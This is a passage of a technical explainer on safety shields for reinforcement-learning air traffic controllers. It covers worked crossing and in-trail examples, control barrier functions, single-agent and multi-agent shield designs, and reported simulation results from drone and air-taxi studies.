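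It may also be unclear which action is "nearest". Slowing by 60 knots and turning by 20 degrees are both changes from holding course, but physics doesn't determine which change is smaller. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to define a distance between discrete actions. A designer would have to choose weights for speed, heading and level changes, and those weights would determine which manoeuvre the aircraft flies.

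Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All three prevented every violation, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Their shields were active during training and neither task involved other traffic, so these results are weak evidence about which method suits a fixed air traffic policy.

### When rules clash or nothing passes

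Suppose another aircraft blocks the right turn in the crossing example, and the ownship cannot safely fly slower than 450 knots. Slowing to 450 knots gives a CPA distance of 4.6 miles, which is too small. The left turn gives 6.5 miles but breaks the right-of-way rule. If all rules have equal force, the agent has no permitted action.

A shield with ranked rules can still select an action when its rules conflict. If separation outranks right of way, the ownship turns left. If right of way ranks higher, it slows down, passes behind the intruder and loses separation. The first ranking is easier to defend, since Annex 2 keeps pilots responsible for avoiding a collision even when they have right of way. Aircraft limits have to rank above both, because the aircraft cannot follow an instruction that exceeds them. Preferences such as avoiding repeated speed changes should rank last.

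The rules must be strictly ranked, so that a lower rule only decides between actions that do equally well on the higher ones. Adding up weighted penalties for broken rules would bring back the trade-offs that make a reward function unreliable as a safeguard.

Sometimes every action fails even the separation check. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield formally cannot be computed when no safe action exists, and that the practical answer is to lower the requirements. If a system enters such a state during operation, they recommend either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

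An air taxi that can hover may be able to brake to a stop, but an airliner cannot. If the left turn were also blocked in the crossing example, the safest remaining action would be to slow to 450 knots. This fallback would reduce the violation but not prevent it, since the aircraft would still pass 4.6 miles apart, so the system should alert a controller or pilot. Krasowski and colleagues also regard one type of fallback, a failsafe controller, as the only feasible replacement when computing the full set of safe actions takes too long.

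### Commands that flicker

A shield that repeats its check at short intervals can issue a series of contradictory instructions. Suppose it checks every 30 seconds and has turned the ownship right by 20 degrees. The policy steers toward the destination, so it keeps proposing a turn back east. After 30 seconds, that turn would give a CPA distance of 4.0 miles, so the shield blocks it. After 60 seconds, the distance would be 5.1 miles, so the shield allows the turn. If the next position report lowers the predicted distance by slightly more than 0.1 miles, the check fails and the shield orders another right turn.

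One remedy is to use two thresholds. The shield could intervene when the predicted separation falls below five miles but let the aircraft turn back only once the predicted separation exceeds seven, which takes two minutes in this example. Small errors would then no longer reverse the command.

Another rule sets a minimum time between changes. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. The shield must keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, but once the inlet valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for at least three seconds. Up to two litres can enter each second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again.

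If a minimum time between turns requires the ownship to keep a new heading for one minute, the shield has to check that whole minute for conflicts before permitting the turn. It also has to store when the last turn began, so checking only present positions is not enough.

### Planning ahead

The shield in the crossing example checks each action up to the CPA. With a shorter look-ahead, it could permit actions that leave no good way to avoid a loss of separation. If it checked only the next two minutes, it would let the aircraft hold course for more than two minutes, because the loss of separation would begin only after 263 seconds.

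At the 150-second mark, the two-minute check would finally block holding course, but only the right turn would still work, with a CPA distance of 7.2 miles. Slowing to 420 knots would give 4.5 miles and turning left 1.6. The check would still permit the slowdown, because separation would be lost about 130 seconds later, just outside the two-minute window. An aircraft that could choose only among those speeds could no longer avoid a loss of separation.

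Alshiekh and colleagues solve this problem by working backwards from the dangerous outcomes. Their method treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment:

1. Engineers write the safety rules in a formal language that can describe sequences of events. A program turns them into a diagram of states, some of which break a rule.
2. They write a simplified model of everything the environment might do, called an abstraction.
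3. The program combines the two. In each state, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the agent then picks an action.
4. It marks every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked one. It repeats this until there is nothing more to mark.
5. The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state.

From any unmarked state, the agent has at least one action that leads to another unmarked state, so it never runs out of safe actions. For the water tank, the combined game had 602 states, and the program built the shield in under a second. Air traffic has continuous positions and many aircraft, so it would need a far larger model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need many more.

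Alshiekh and colleagues' shield also interferes less than the one in the crossing example, because it would let the ownship hold course for as long as a later action could still prevent a loss of separation. The CPA check blocks holding course more than four minutes in advance because it assumes that no further instruction will follow. Controllers plan on the same assumption, so the least restrictive shield is not necessarily the best one for air traffic.

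### From 2018 to 2025

In 2015, Bloem and others proposed attaching shields to reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning and presented the work at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2018. They tested the shields on small grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and a submarine video game. The shielded agents broke no safety rule and earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that shielding can also be interpreted within supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller can disable certain actions of a lower-level one.

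Könighofer and colleagues published their review in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025. By then, researchers had built shields for continuous systems, groups of agents and agents that see only part of their surroundings. The review still describes applications in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps, and its demonstrations use drones on a small grid.

### A guarantee about the model

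A shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the world is right. Könighofer and colleagues stress in their review that a shield cannot protect against hazards its model leaves out. In the formal game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent automatically wins if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the guarantee does not cover what happens next.

The crossing example assumes that the intruder holds its course and speed. Suppose the ownship slows to 420 knots, which is predicted to make the aircraft pass 6.4 miles apart, but the intruder also slows to 420 knots. They would then pass 2.8 miles apart, the same distance as if neither had slowed. The shield would have followed its rules at the moment of decision. It could still resolve the conflict later, but only if it detected the intruder's change in time and still had an action that worked.

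According to Krasowski and colleagues, a formal guarantee requires a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. After four minutes at 480 knots, an intruder that turned by 20 degrees would be about 11 miles from its predicted straight-line position. A shield that allowed for turns in both directions would block many harmless actions in busy airspace. One way to weaken the requirement, already used for cars and robots, is "legal safety", which does not hold the agent at fault for unavoidable violations caused by others. This makes sense for assigning blame, but passengers also need protection from collisions that other aircraft cause.

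A shield can also accept a small risk. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of a bad outcome stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone flying between buildings in wind, which has a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course at each step. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps, the drone learned to fly between the buildings but kept a little farther from them than an unshielded drone did. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour.

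If a shield allows a small risk at each step on the assumption that all later steps will be safe, the agent can take a risk at every step and exceed the limit on total risk. Heck and colleagues proved that no probabilistic shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

The proof needs only one random event. Suppose the overall risk limit is 50 per cent, and the agent ends up in one of two situations with equal probability. In each, it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail. A policy that chooses the failing action in only one situation has a total risk of exactly 50 per cent, which is allowed, while a policy that chooses it in both always fails. The shield has information only about the situation that occurs, so it cannot distinguish the two policies. It must either block the allowed policy or let through the one that always fails.

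### Control barrier functions

A separation rule sets a boundary, while a *control barrier function* limits how fast an action may use up the margin before that boundary. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. One simple candidate is the distance between two aircraft minus five miles. At each step, the action must satisfy

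$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

If two aircraft are 15 miles apart, $h$ is 10. With $\gamma = 0.1$, at least nine miles of that margin must remain after the next step, and with $\gamma = 0.5$, at least five. A smaller $\gamma$ is therefore stricter. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that it keeps the system farther from the boundary. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition only requires the aircraft to be at least five miles apart at the next step.

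*Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) notes that the lower limit on $h$ shrinks exponentially. After $k$ steps, the limit is $(1-\gamma)^k$ times the starting margin and never becomes negative, so a system that starts in a safe state and meets the condition at every step stays safe.

This guarantee requires a suitable action to exist in every safe state, and the designer has to prove that it does. Defining $h$ as distance minus five miles does not meet this requirement for airliners. If two airliners are 5.1 miles apart and flying straight at each other, $h$ is still positive, but neither can turn or slow down quickly enough to keep them five miles apart.

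The same function also leads to poor choices in the crossing example. The aircraft start 53.8 miles apart, so $h$ is 48.8. With 30-second steps and $\gamma = 0.125$, the condition permits every action except the right turn, which would give the largest CPA distance. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it permits only the left turn, which breaks the right-of-way rule. The right turn fails the condition because it points the ownship more directly at the intruder's current position, so the distance shrinks fastest at first. A better function would also depend on relative velocity.

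Engineers can trace a five-mile rule to an official document and explain a blocked action in one sentence. No aviation rule specifies a barrier function's $\gamma$, so engineers have to tune it and justify the result. However, a well-designed barrier function restricts an aircraft gradually as the margin shrinks, whereas a fixed rule may permit an action at one step and block it at the next. A barrier function on distance doesn't specify which aircraft should give way, so a shield would still need a separate right-of-way rule.

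Computation can also be harder, because finding the best action under the discrete-time condition is generally a nonconvex problem, in which a solver can settle on a suboptimal one (*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, 2026). If the policy has only a few actions to choose from, the shield can avoid this by testing each of them.

### Diffusion-AC masks actions, but not for separation

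*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Diffusion-AC, a learned controller with a built-in mask. The controller steers one simulated aircraft through traffic that follows fixed routes and does not react. Every 30 seconds, the aircraft can turn five degrees left or right or hold its heading, speed up or slow down by 50 knots or hold its speed, and climb or descend one level or hold its altitude, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combined actions.

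The network starts with 27 random scores and refines them in ten steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The aim is to keep several good manoeuvres available instead of settling on one. The mask then removes infeasible actions. If $y_a$ is the final score of action $a$ and $F$ is the set of feasible actions, the probability of a feasible action is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_{b \in F} e^{y_b}},$$

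and every other action has a probability of zero. An aircraft on the highest of the three levels, for example, cannot climb, which rules out nine of the 27 combinations.

The mask enforces aircraft limits and fixed procedures. Li and colleagues say they do not mask an action merely because it may reduce separation, and instead use penalties in training to address that risk. In their busiest test, with 48 intruders, the aircraft came within ten kilometres of another at the same level in 2.8 per cent of 1,000 episodes. It had a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which they define as coming within 200 metres of another aircraft at the same level, in 1.2 per cent. A policy trained with PPO had rates of 10.7 and 6.4 per cent. The team tested the system without several of its other parts but never without the mask, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

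Adding a separation check would only require removing more actions from $F$. Aircraft limits always leave at least one action, such as changing nothing, but a separation check might remove every action. The sum in the formula would then be zero and the probabilities undefined, so Diffusion-AC would need a fallback action.

### Action-stacking changes commands without checking them

Carvell and colleagues built a layer called online action-stacking, which merges small commands into one instruction. It relies on a training penalty for giving another instruction within a minute of the last. The penalty is largest immediately after an instruction and then shrinks, so the policy learns to give several in a row and then pause.

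If the trained policy proposes a ten-degree right turn, the system updates the commanded heading in the observation, leaves the aircraft's position and speed unchanged, and runs the policy again. It repeats this until the policy proposes no action or an instruction for another aircraft, then combines the proposed changes into one clearance. In one case, the combined clearance was a 70-degree right turn.

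In tests with two aircraft following routes, the policy without the penalty issued an average of 113 instructions per half-hour episode, often alternating between left and right. The penalty reduced this to 14.5, and stacking reduced it to 7.2. A policy that could directly choose any of the larger turns issued 6.3 instructions, but it needed 37 actions instead of the stacked policy's five.

The stacking step doesn't check the distance between aircraft, so it can't block instructions that bring them too close together. In a separate test, the researchers also trained the policy to avoid conflicts, but aircraft still lost the required five miles of separation in one of 100 episodes. With the 37-action policy, this happened in nine episodes.

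A system could combine stacking with a shield, but the shield should check the combined clearance after stacking, since that is the instruction the pilot would receive. In the crossing example, leaving right of way aside, a 10-degree left turn gives a CPA distance of 1.9 miles, while a 20-degree turn gives 6.5 miles. If the shield checked each small turn separately, it would reject the first 10-degree turn, and the policy could never build up to the 20-degree one.

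## What happens when many aircraft are shielded at once?

A shield that compares one aircraft with one intruder can usually find a safe action. A third aircraft makes this harder because a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may cause another, as *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) points out. Encounters with more than one intruder are rarer than those with one, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory found in archived radar data that they happen more often than expected. Shields can also interfere with each other if every aircraft has its own.

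### Three aircraft in a line

Suppose aircraft A, B and C fly along the same route at the same level, with A at the back and C at the front. The gaps between them are six nautical miles, and the separation minimum is five. A and B are flying at 450 knots and C at 420. Each can choose 420, 450 or 480 knots. Each shield checks the next five minutes and assumes that the other aircraft keep their present speeds. B's shield gets these results:

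| B's speed (knots) | Gap to A after five minutes (nautical miles) | Gap to C after five minutes (nautical miles) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 3.5 | 6.0 | Blocked because of A |
| 450 | 6.0 | 3.5 | Blocked because of C |
| 480 | 8.5 | 1.0 | Blocked because of C |

Aircraft B has to slow down to stay clear of aircraft C, but then aircraft A catches up with it. Every action B can take fails. The conflict could be solved if C sped up to 450 knots, or if A and B both slowed to 420, but B's shield can't do either because it controls only B.

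C's shield detects the same conflict with B and requires C to speed up. If B's fallback action is to slow down, both aircraft respond at once. C's speeding up would have been enough, but B's slowdown creates a new conflict with A.

A shield that chose all three speeds together would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to consider. Only the ten in which no aircraft is faster than the one ahead are safe.

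### When everyone has to give way

Right-of-way rules can fail when three aircraft converge. Suppose three aircraft fly towards the same point at the same speed and level, from directions 120 degrees apart. Each must give way to the aircraft on its right but also hold its course and speed for the aircraft on its left, and it cannot do both.

A shield that checks distances can still permit turns that together cause a collision. If three aircraft are each 40 miles from the point where their paths meet, and the shield assumes that the other two will fly straight on, a ten-degree turn in either direction gives a closest distance of 6.0 miles to both, so the shield would permit a left or a right turn. But if one aircraft turns left and another turns right, their new paths cross and they reach the crossing at the same moment. They collide unless a later check changes one of the turns. If all three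 turn right, they pass 12.0 miles apart.

A shared convention, such as always turning right, avoids this problem without communication. Airliners instead communicate to avoid collisions. According to the FAA, TCAS coordinates its response with the intruding aircraft if that aircraft also carries TCAS.

### One shield for all aircraft

The most direct solution is a central shield that checks all the aircraft's proposed actions together. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) builds one by extending the safety game that Alshiekh and colleagues used for a single agent. If the combined action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. In the line example, it would leave A and B alone and speed up C.

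Shielding many aircraft at once is difficult because the number of possible combinations of their actions is so large. Ten aircraft with three actions each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint actions at every step. A computer can check that many quickly, but a shield that plans ahead has to consider sequences of joint actions, and there are about 3.5 billion sequences of two steps. With 27 actions per aircraft, as in Diffusion-AC, ten aircraft have about 206 trillion joint actions at a single step.

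ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their central shield on four small grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The shield prevented every collision during and after training. On three of the maps, the shielded agents also learned better routes than unshielded ones. But the team could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

A central shield also requires every aircraft to send its proposed action and wait for a reply before acting, so a lost message could leave an aircraft without an approved action.

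### One shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore divided the map into regions, each with its own *factored shield* that checks only the agents inside it. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield rejects the request, the agent stays where it is. Because of this possibility, the shield it is leaving can't give its place to another agent before the move is certain.

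With this design, four agents completed 20,000 training episodes without a collision in each of two navigation tasks. Without shields, they collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the second task, however, the shielded agents earned less reward than the unshielded ones.

The arrangement resembles air traffic control sectors, in which controllers hand aircraft over at the boundary. However, the default action is "stay", which an airliner cannot do. A version for airliners would need a holding pattern or some other safe way to wait, and the shield would have to reserve airspace for it. Aircraft most need a shield at busy merges, but *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) points out that factoring saves little computation if many agents meet in one region.

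### Independent shields computed in advance

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into individual shields that need no communication during operation. Each agent receives a list of permitted actions for every situation, and any combination of actions from these lists must be safe.

For each situation, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries adding other actions, one agent at a time, and keeps an addition only if every joint action it creates is safe. It also rejects an addition if the agents could no longer determine the shield's next state from their observations.

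In the line example, if the algorithm starts with all three aircraft at 420 knots, it can let C choose any speed, but A and B must stay at 420. This keeps three of the ten safe combinations. If it starts with A at 420 and the other two at 450, it keeps four. No set of independent lists can keep more than four, because letting one aircraft speed up limits how far the aircraft ahead may slow down.

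Melcer and colleagues compare the result to right of way, because an agent with lower priority must allow for anything the higher-priority agent may do. In their tests with two agents, each with five actions, the independent shields permitted slightly fewer of the 25 joint actions than the central shield did, an average of 22.07 compared with 23.30. These averages include many situations in which the agents are far apart and need no coordination, so the difference could be larger in dense traffic.

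Another test used two simulated particles with momentum, which had to brake early to avoid a collision. When the agents started at random positions and could observe positions but not speeds, unshielded agents broke the safety rules about 116 times in 100 episodes. Shielded agents never broke them, because their shields calculated the speeds from successive positions.

The method still requires computing the central shield first, and all agents must classify the situation the same way. If two aircraft receive different position reports, they may look up different lists, and the guarantee no longer holds. Melcer and colleagues also report that early versions of their environment models contained "subtle but serious bugs", although their environments were far simpler than real airspace.

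*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents a way to build shields for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. With its better-performing shield, the agents had no collisions and still reached their targets at a high rate.

### Shields that rely on promises

B's problem in the line example is solved if its shield can rely on A to stay clear of B. B then only has to stay clear of C, so it can slow to 420 knots. A's shield must therefore leave enough room for B to slow down at any time. In this case, A has two minutes to react before the gap falls to five miles.

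Brorholt and colleagues apply this reasoning to a line of cars. The last car's shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, without relying on a guarantee from any other car. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and provides the same one for the car in front of it, and so on up the line. Each shield needs only its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them.

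A central shield for three cars took 78 minutes to compute, even after the researchers had shortened the longest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50. Shields based on promises took three seconds for the same task. With the 200-metre limit restored, one such shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the researchers copied it to all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The best unshielded policy kept the cars closer together, which was the goal of the task, but it did so at the risk of a crash.

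The researchers wrote the promises by hand and had to put the agents in a fixed order, so that each relies only on promises from agents before it. Aircraft following each other have a natural order, but there is none when three aircraft must give way to one another in a circle.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such circular promises. Its program checks a complete set of promises at once and accepts it only if the promises together guarantee safety and every agent will always have at least one action that keeps them.

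In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can choose either. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm could also give one agent this extra freedom, but it would choose which one arbitrarily. Adalat and colleagues' program tries different approved sets of promises during training and favours those that earn the most reward.

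In one of the six benchmarks, a warehouse robot can block another that is carrying a shelf. Promises let both robots keep working. Without them, the blocking robot could be left with no permitted actions, because none was safe against everything the other robot might do. The search for promises can be long. In the largest benchmarks, the program examined up to 12,001 sets of promises and approved at most 390.

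| Design | Communication during operation | Main requirement | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | All proposed actions and corrections | Few agents and a reliable link | Two agents on grid maps |
| Factored (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Actions within each region, requests at borders | Few agents per region and a safe way to wait | Up to four agents |
| Decentralised (Melcer and colleagues) | None between shields | A central shield to split and a shared view of the situation | Two agents |
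| Ordered promises (Brorholt and colleagues) | None between shields | Handwritten promises without circular reliance | Nine controlled cars, ten chemical production units |
| Mutual promises (Adalat and colleagues) | None between shields | An accurate finite model and enough information for each agent to find its own permitted actions | Six simulated tasks without aircraft |

In the designs without communication, coordination happens earlier, when engineers compute the shields. Rival operators could keep their policies private but would have to agree on compatible shields, and they might disagree about who should give way. In simulations of mixed drone fleets, Sharifi and colleagues found that the outcome favoured one company's policy even when the fleets had similar equipment. A shield with built-in priorities could make such an advantage permanent.

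### Safe for every pair, unsafe for three

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) combine a shield for pairs of aircraft with a policy trained to avoid meeting several aircraft at once. Their design, Layered Safe MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning), is the only one here tested on simulated air taxis.

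The shield uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates the situations from which a system can still avoid danger. Unlike the closest-point-of-approach check, it does not assume straight flight but finds the greatest distance two aircraft could keep if both manoeuvred as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{actions of both}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \text{distance}(t),$$

where $s$ describes their relative position and heading and both speeds. If $V(s)$ is at least the required distance, the two aircraft can stay safe. If it is smaller, no manoeuvre can prevent a violation.

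The calculation includes limits on speed, acceleration and turning, which matter because the air taxis in the study rely on their wings for lift and cannot stop or hover. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and engineers need to do it only once, before flight. But each additional aircraft adds variables, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

Checking each pair separately avoids the full calculation for the group but can miss dangers. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an air taxi flies at 110 knots towards two others about 1.3 kilometres ahead, one to the left of its path and one to the right. Each pair could avoid a violation if it were alone. With all three present, every aircraft tries to avoid the others, but they still come too close. The first taxi is in a *leaky corner*, a situation inside the safe set for each pair but outside the safe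 set for the whole group. Nobody has found a way to locate all these corners without repeating the full calculation.

*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) presents an earlier method that assigns responsibility for avoiding each conflict and can guarantee safety for three vehicles. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) explains that in this method only one vehicle in each pair takes avoiding action, and each vehicle avoids at most one other. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can take one, but four vehicles form six pairs, so at least two are left uncovered if all six are in conflict. With more than three vehicles, the 2016 method offers no guarantee, though it performed better than simply applying the pairwise solution.

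### How Layered Safe MARL avoids the corners

Choi and colleagues try to keep aircraft out of situations that could contain a leaky corner. They calculate a *potential conflict range*, beyond which an aircraft can stay safe from a neighbour even if that neighbour behaves in the worst possible way. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, this range is 4,600 feet. If only one neighbour is inside it, the aircraft can cooperate with that neighbour while the others keep away. If two or more are inside, the required manoeuvres may be incompatible.

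At each step, an aircraft goes through three stages:

1. The policy proposes a turn rate and an acceleration.
2. A second program calculates the safety margin, $V$ minus the required distance, for every neighbour within observation range. It selects the neighbour with the smallest margin.
3. The shield adjusts the action so that this margin does not shrink too quickly, using it as a control barrier function.

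If two aircraft select each other, each computes the safe pair of actions closest to the pair their policies proposed, then carries out its own action from that pair. Each aircraft must know both proposals, and the method works only if the other aircraft also carries out its calculated action. The shield can also plan for the worst behaviour of an uncooperative neighbour, but that requires a larger margin.

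The shield ignores all other neighbours at that step, so training has to make crowded encounters less common. If at least two neighbours are within the potential conflict range $R$, the policy pays a penalty:

$$\sum_j \max(0,\,R-|r_j|)\ \max(0,\,-r_j\cdot v_j).$$

Here $r_j$ and $v_j$ are neighbour $j$'s position and velocity relative to the aircraft. The penalty grows as a neighbour gets closer and approaches faster, and it is zero for a neighbour that is moving away. There is no penalty for a single neighbour because the shield can handle it.

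Training begins without the shield or the penalty. Halfway through, the researchers switch both on and gradually increase the required distance from zero. Without this gradual increase, the policies became too cautious. Because the shield is active during training, it influences what the policy learns, unlike a shield added only at inference time.

### Results with drones

Choi and colleagues flew three small Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing sites. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method. They took 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the shield but flown with it, because the shield kept one drone away from the others, making it miss its first waypoint and go round again. This shows how a shield can disrupt a policy that has never trained with it. But the paper gives only one time for each policy, and the drones did not have to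 detect each other because a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

In simulation, the team trained policies with four drones and tested them with eight. The layered method never violated the half-metre safety distance in 25 episodes. A method that learned its own barrier function violated it in 9.1 per cent of the recorded data, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no model of how the drones move. A method with a simpler, hand-designed barrier function violated it in 8.8 per cent.

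Another simulation compared nine ways of training the policy, all tested with the shield active. Drones violated the safety distance only when their random starting positions were already too close together. A shield can only try to correct such a violation, because it exists before the shield makes its first decision.

The penalty made little difference for drones. Policies trained with the shield but no penalty were slightly faster in all three test layouts, while those trained with the penalty usually had fewer crowded encounters. Penalising the policy whenever the shield intervened reduced crowded encounters much further, from 15.1 to 6.9 per cent of the data in the six-drone test, but those drones also reached fewer waypoints, 1.74 on average instead of 2.42.

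### Results with air taxis

The air-taxi simulations represent heavy traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area after central traffic control has failed. In one scenario, eight taxis merge into a single corridor. In the other, sixteen fly along two corridors that cross. The taxis are required to stay 1,500 feet apart. A poster by Choi and colleagues describes the policy trained without the shield as "safety filtered" too, so the comparison is mainly between training methods. The table gives averages over 25 episodes and shows losses of separation and crowded encounters as shares of the recorded data.

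| Scenario and training | Travel time (seconds) | Loss of separation | Several neighbours in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, no shield in training | 675.6 | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merge, shield only | 617.9 | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merge, shield and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, no shield in training | 987.4 | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, shield only | 780.5 | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, shield and penalty | 660.8 | 0.056% | 1.6% |

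The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios compared with training without the shield. The paper's abstract also mentions shorter distances, but its results include only travel times. Losses of separation fell by more than half at the merge and hardly changed at the crossing. They never reached zero, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only pairs of aircraft.

At the merge, crowded encounters were more common with the full method (3.2 per cent) than with training without the shield (2.4 per cent), even though the full method includes a penalty meant to prevent them. Faster flights may explain part of the difference. If the percentages refer to time in the air, they correspond to about 14 seconds per flight with the full method and 16 seconds without the shield in training.

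At the crossing, training with the shield alone shortened flights by about a fifth but more than doubled the share of data with a loss of separation. Adding the penalty brought that share back to about its original level and made the flights faster still. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. All the taxis flew at one altitude, so they could not resolve a conflict by climbing or descending.

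## Do shields make learned controllers safer in tests?

The most direct test of a shield is to run the same trained policy through the same traffic with and without it. Very few studies have done this with several aircraft, and no published test appears to have used a shield that enforced an official separation minimum or right-of-way rule. Figures for how often learned policies comply with right of way are also missing. The closest test is Zongo and Wei's simulation of delivery drones, in which blocking actions made no measurable difference to safety.

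### Comparisons with and without a safety layer

The clearest positive result comes from a single drone flying among obstacles. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tested the same learned policy on 36 missions, each flown with and without a deterministic shield. Fifteen missions succeeded only with the shield and two only without it. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about twice in a thousand tries. However, the team seems to have used the same 36 missions to revise the shield, which would make it look more effective than it is.

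Even so, the shielded drone crashed in nine missions, and the shield was steering in seven of those crashes. An earlier version of the shield was steering in ten of eleven crashes. In all eight of that version's crashes where direction could be measured, the drone was moving in a direction its camera could not see. The shield's replacement actions therefore need to be checked as carefully as the learned controller's original actions.

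Average crash rates can hide this kind of failure. A shield that prevents ten collisions and causes ten others has the same average crash rate as no shield. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) avoids this problem in its comparison of two ways to choose an avoiding manoeuvre. It tested both methods on identical encounters with identical random sensor errors. It separately counted the collisions each method caused, and its statistical test used only encounters in which exactly one method led to a collision.

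Few multi-aircraft studies test a controller both with and without its shield. Choi and colleagues compared training methods with the shield always on, and Li and colleagues never switched off Diffusion-AC's mask. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) estimates how often a safety layer would be needed. When three aircraft shared a single corridor, they were closer together than the separation minimum 1 per cent of the time. A shield should act before separation is lost, so this figure is not the rate at which it would override the controller.

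*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) is an early comparison of the same airliner policy with and without an added layer, but the layer contained no rules. The policy, which controlled speed, was trained on one simple route layout and tested on three harder ones. At each decision, the added layer made five copies of the observation and added small random errors to each. It ran the policy five times on each copy, each time switching off a random fifth of the units in two layers of the policy's network. It then drew one action for each copy from the results and chose among these actions by majority vote.

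The layer helped most in the second test layout. The average number of aircraft (apparently out of 30) that crossed the sector without coming within three nautical miles of another rose from 25.7 to 29.8 in normal traffic and from 18.8 to 29.2 in dense traffic. The gains were much smaller in light traffic. Adding errors to the observation without switching off any units worked slightly better than the full layer in all three layouts. An action that wins a vote across these altered observations doesn't depend on the exact input values, which may be why it works better in unfamiliar airspace. But the layer never calculates a distance, so it can still approve an action that leads directly to a loss of separation.

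### Zongo and Wei's two filters

Zongo and Wei asked whether a safety layer should correct a policy's actions or its observations. They simulated about 65 drones per episode on crossing and merging routes roughly ten kilometres long. Once a second, each drone sped up or slowed down by 2.57 metres per second (five knots) or held its speed.

The policy follows the design in Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. It observes up to five intruders within 500 metres. In training, each of these intruders adds a small penalty that grows as the distance shrinks, plus a full point if the distance falls to 100 metres, which counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

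The policy learned with accurate positions, and Zongo and Wei then degraded the satellite navigation. Each drone broadcasts the position from its own receiver, so a faulty receiver also misleads the drones around it. The policy receives

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi,$$

where $s$ is the true state of the traffic, $\xi$ is a false one and $R$ is the severity of the degradation, from 0 to 1. The false state can be wrong by up to 60 metres in each coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. A simulated attacker chooses it to hide danger, so drones that are closing on each other appear farther apart than they are, or even seem to be separating. Headings stay accurate.

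Both filters start with the same calculation. They assume a severity, $R_{\max}$, and find the most dangerous traffic situation that could have produced the observation. With $R_{\max} = 0.7$, this moves each drone in a pair up to 42 metres towards the other in each coordinate. The two designs use the result differently:

- The *action filter* tests all three speed commands against a control barrier function and picks the permitted one closest to the policy's choice. If none passes, it picks the one with the smallest violation.
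- The *observation filter* gives the worst-case situation to the policy as its observation and leaves the resulting action alone.

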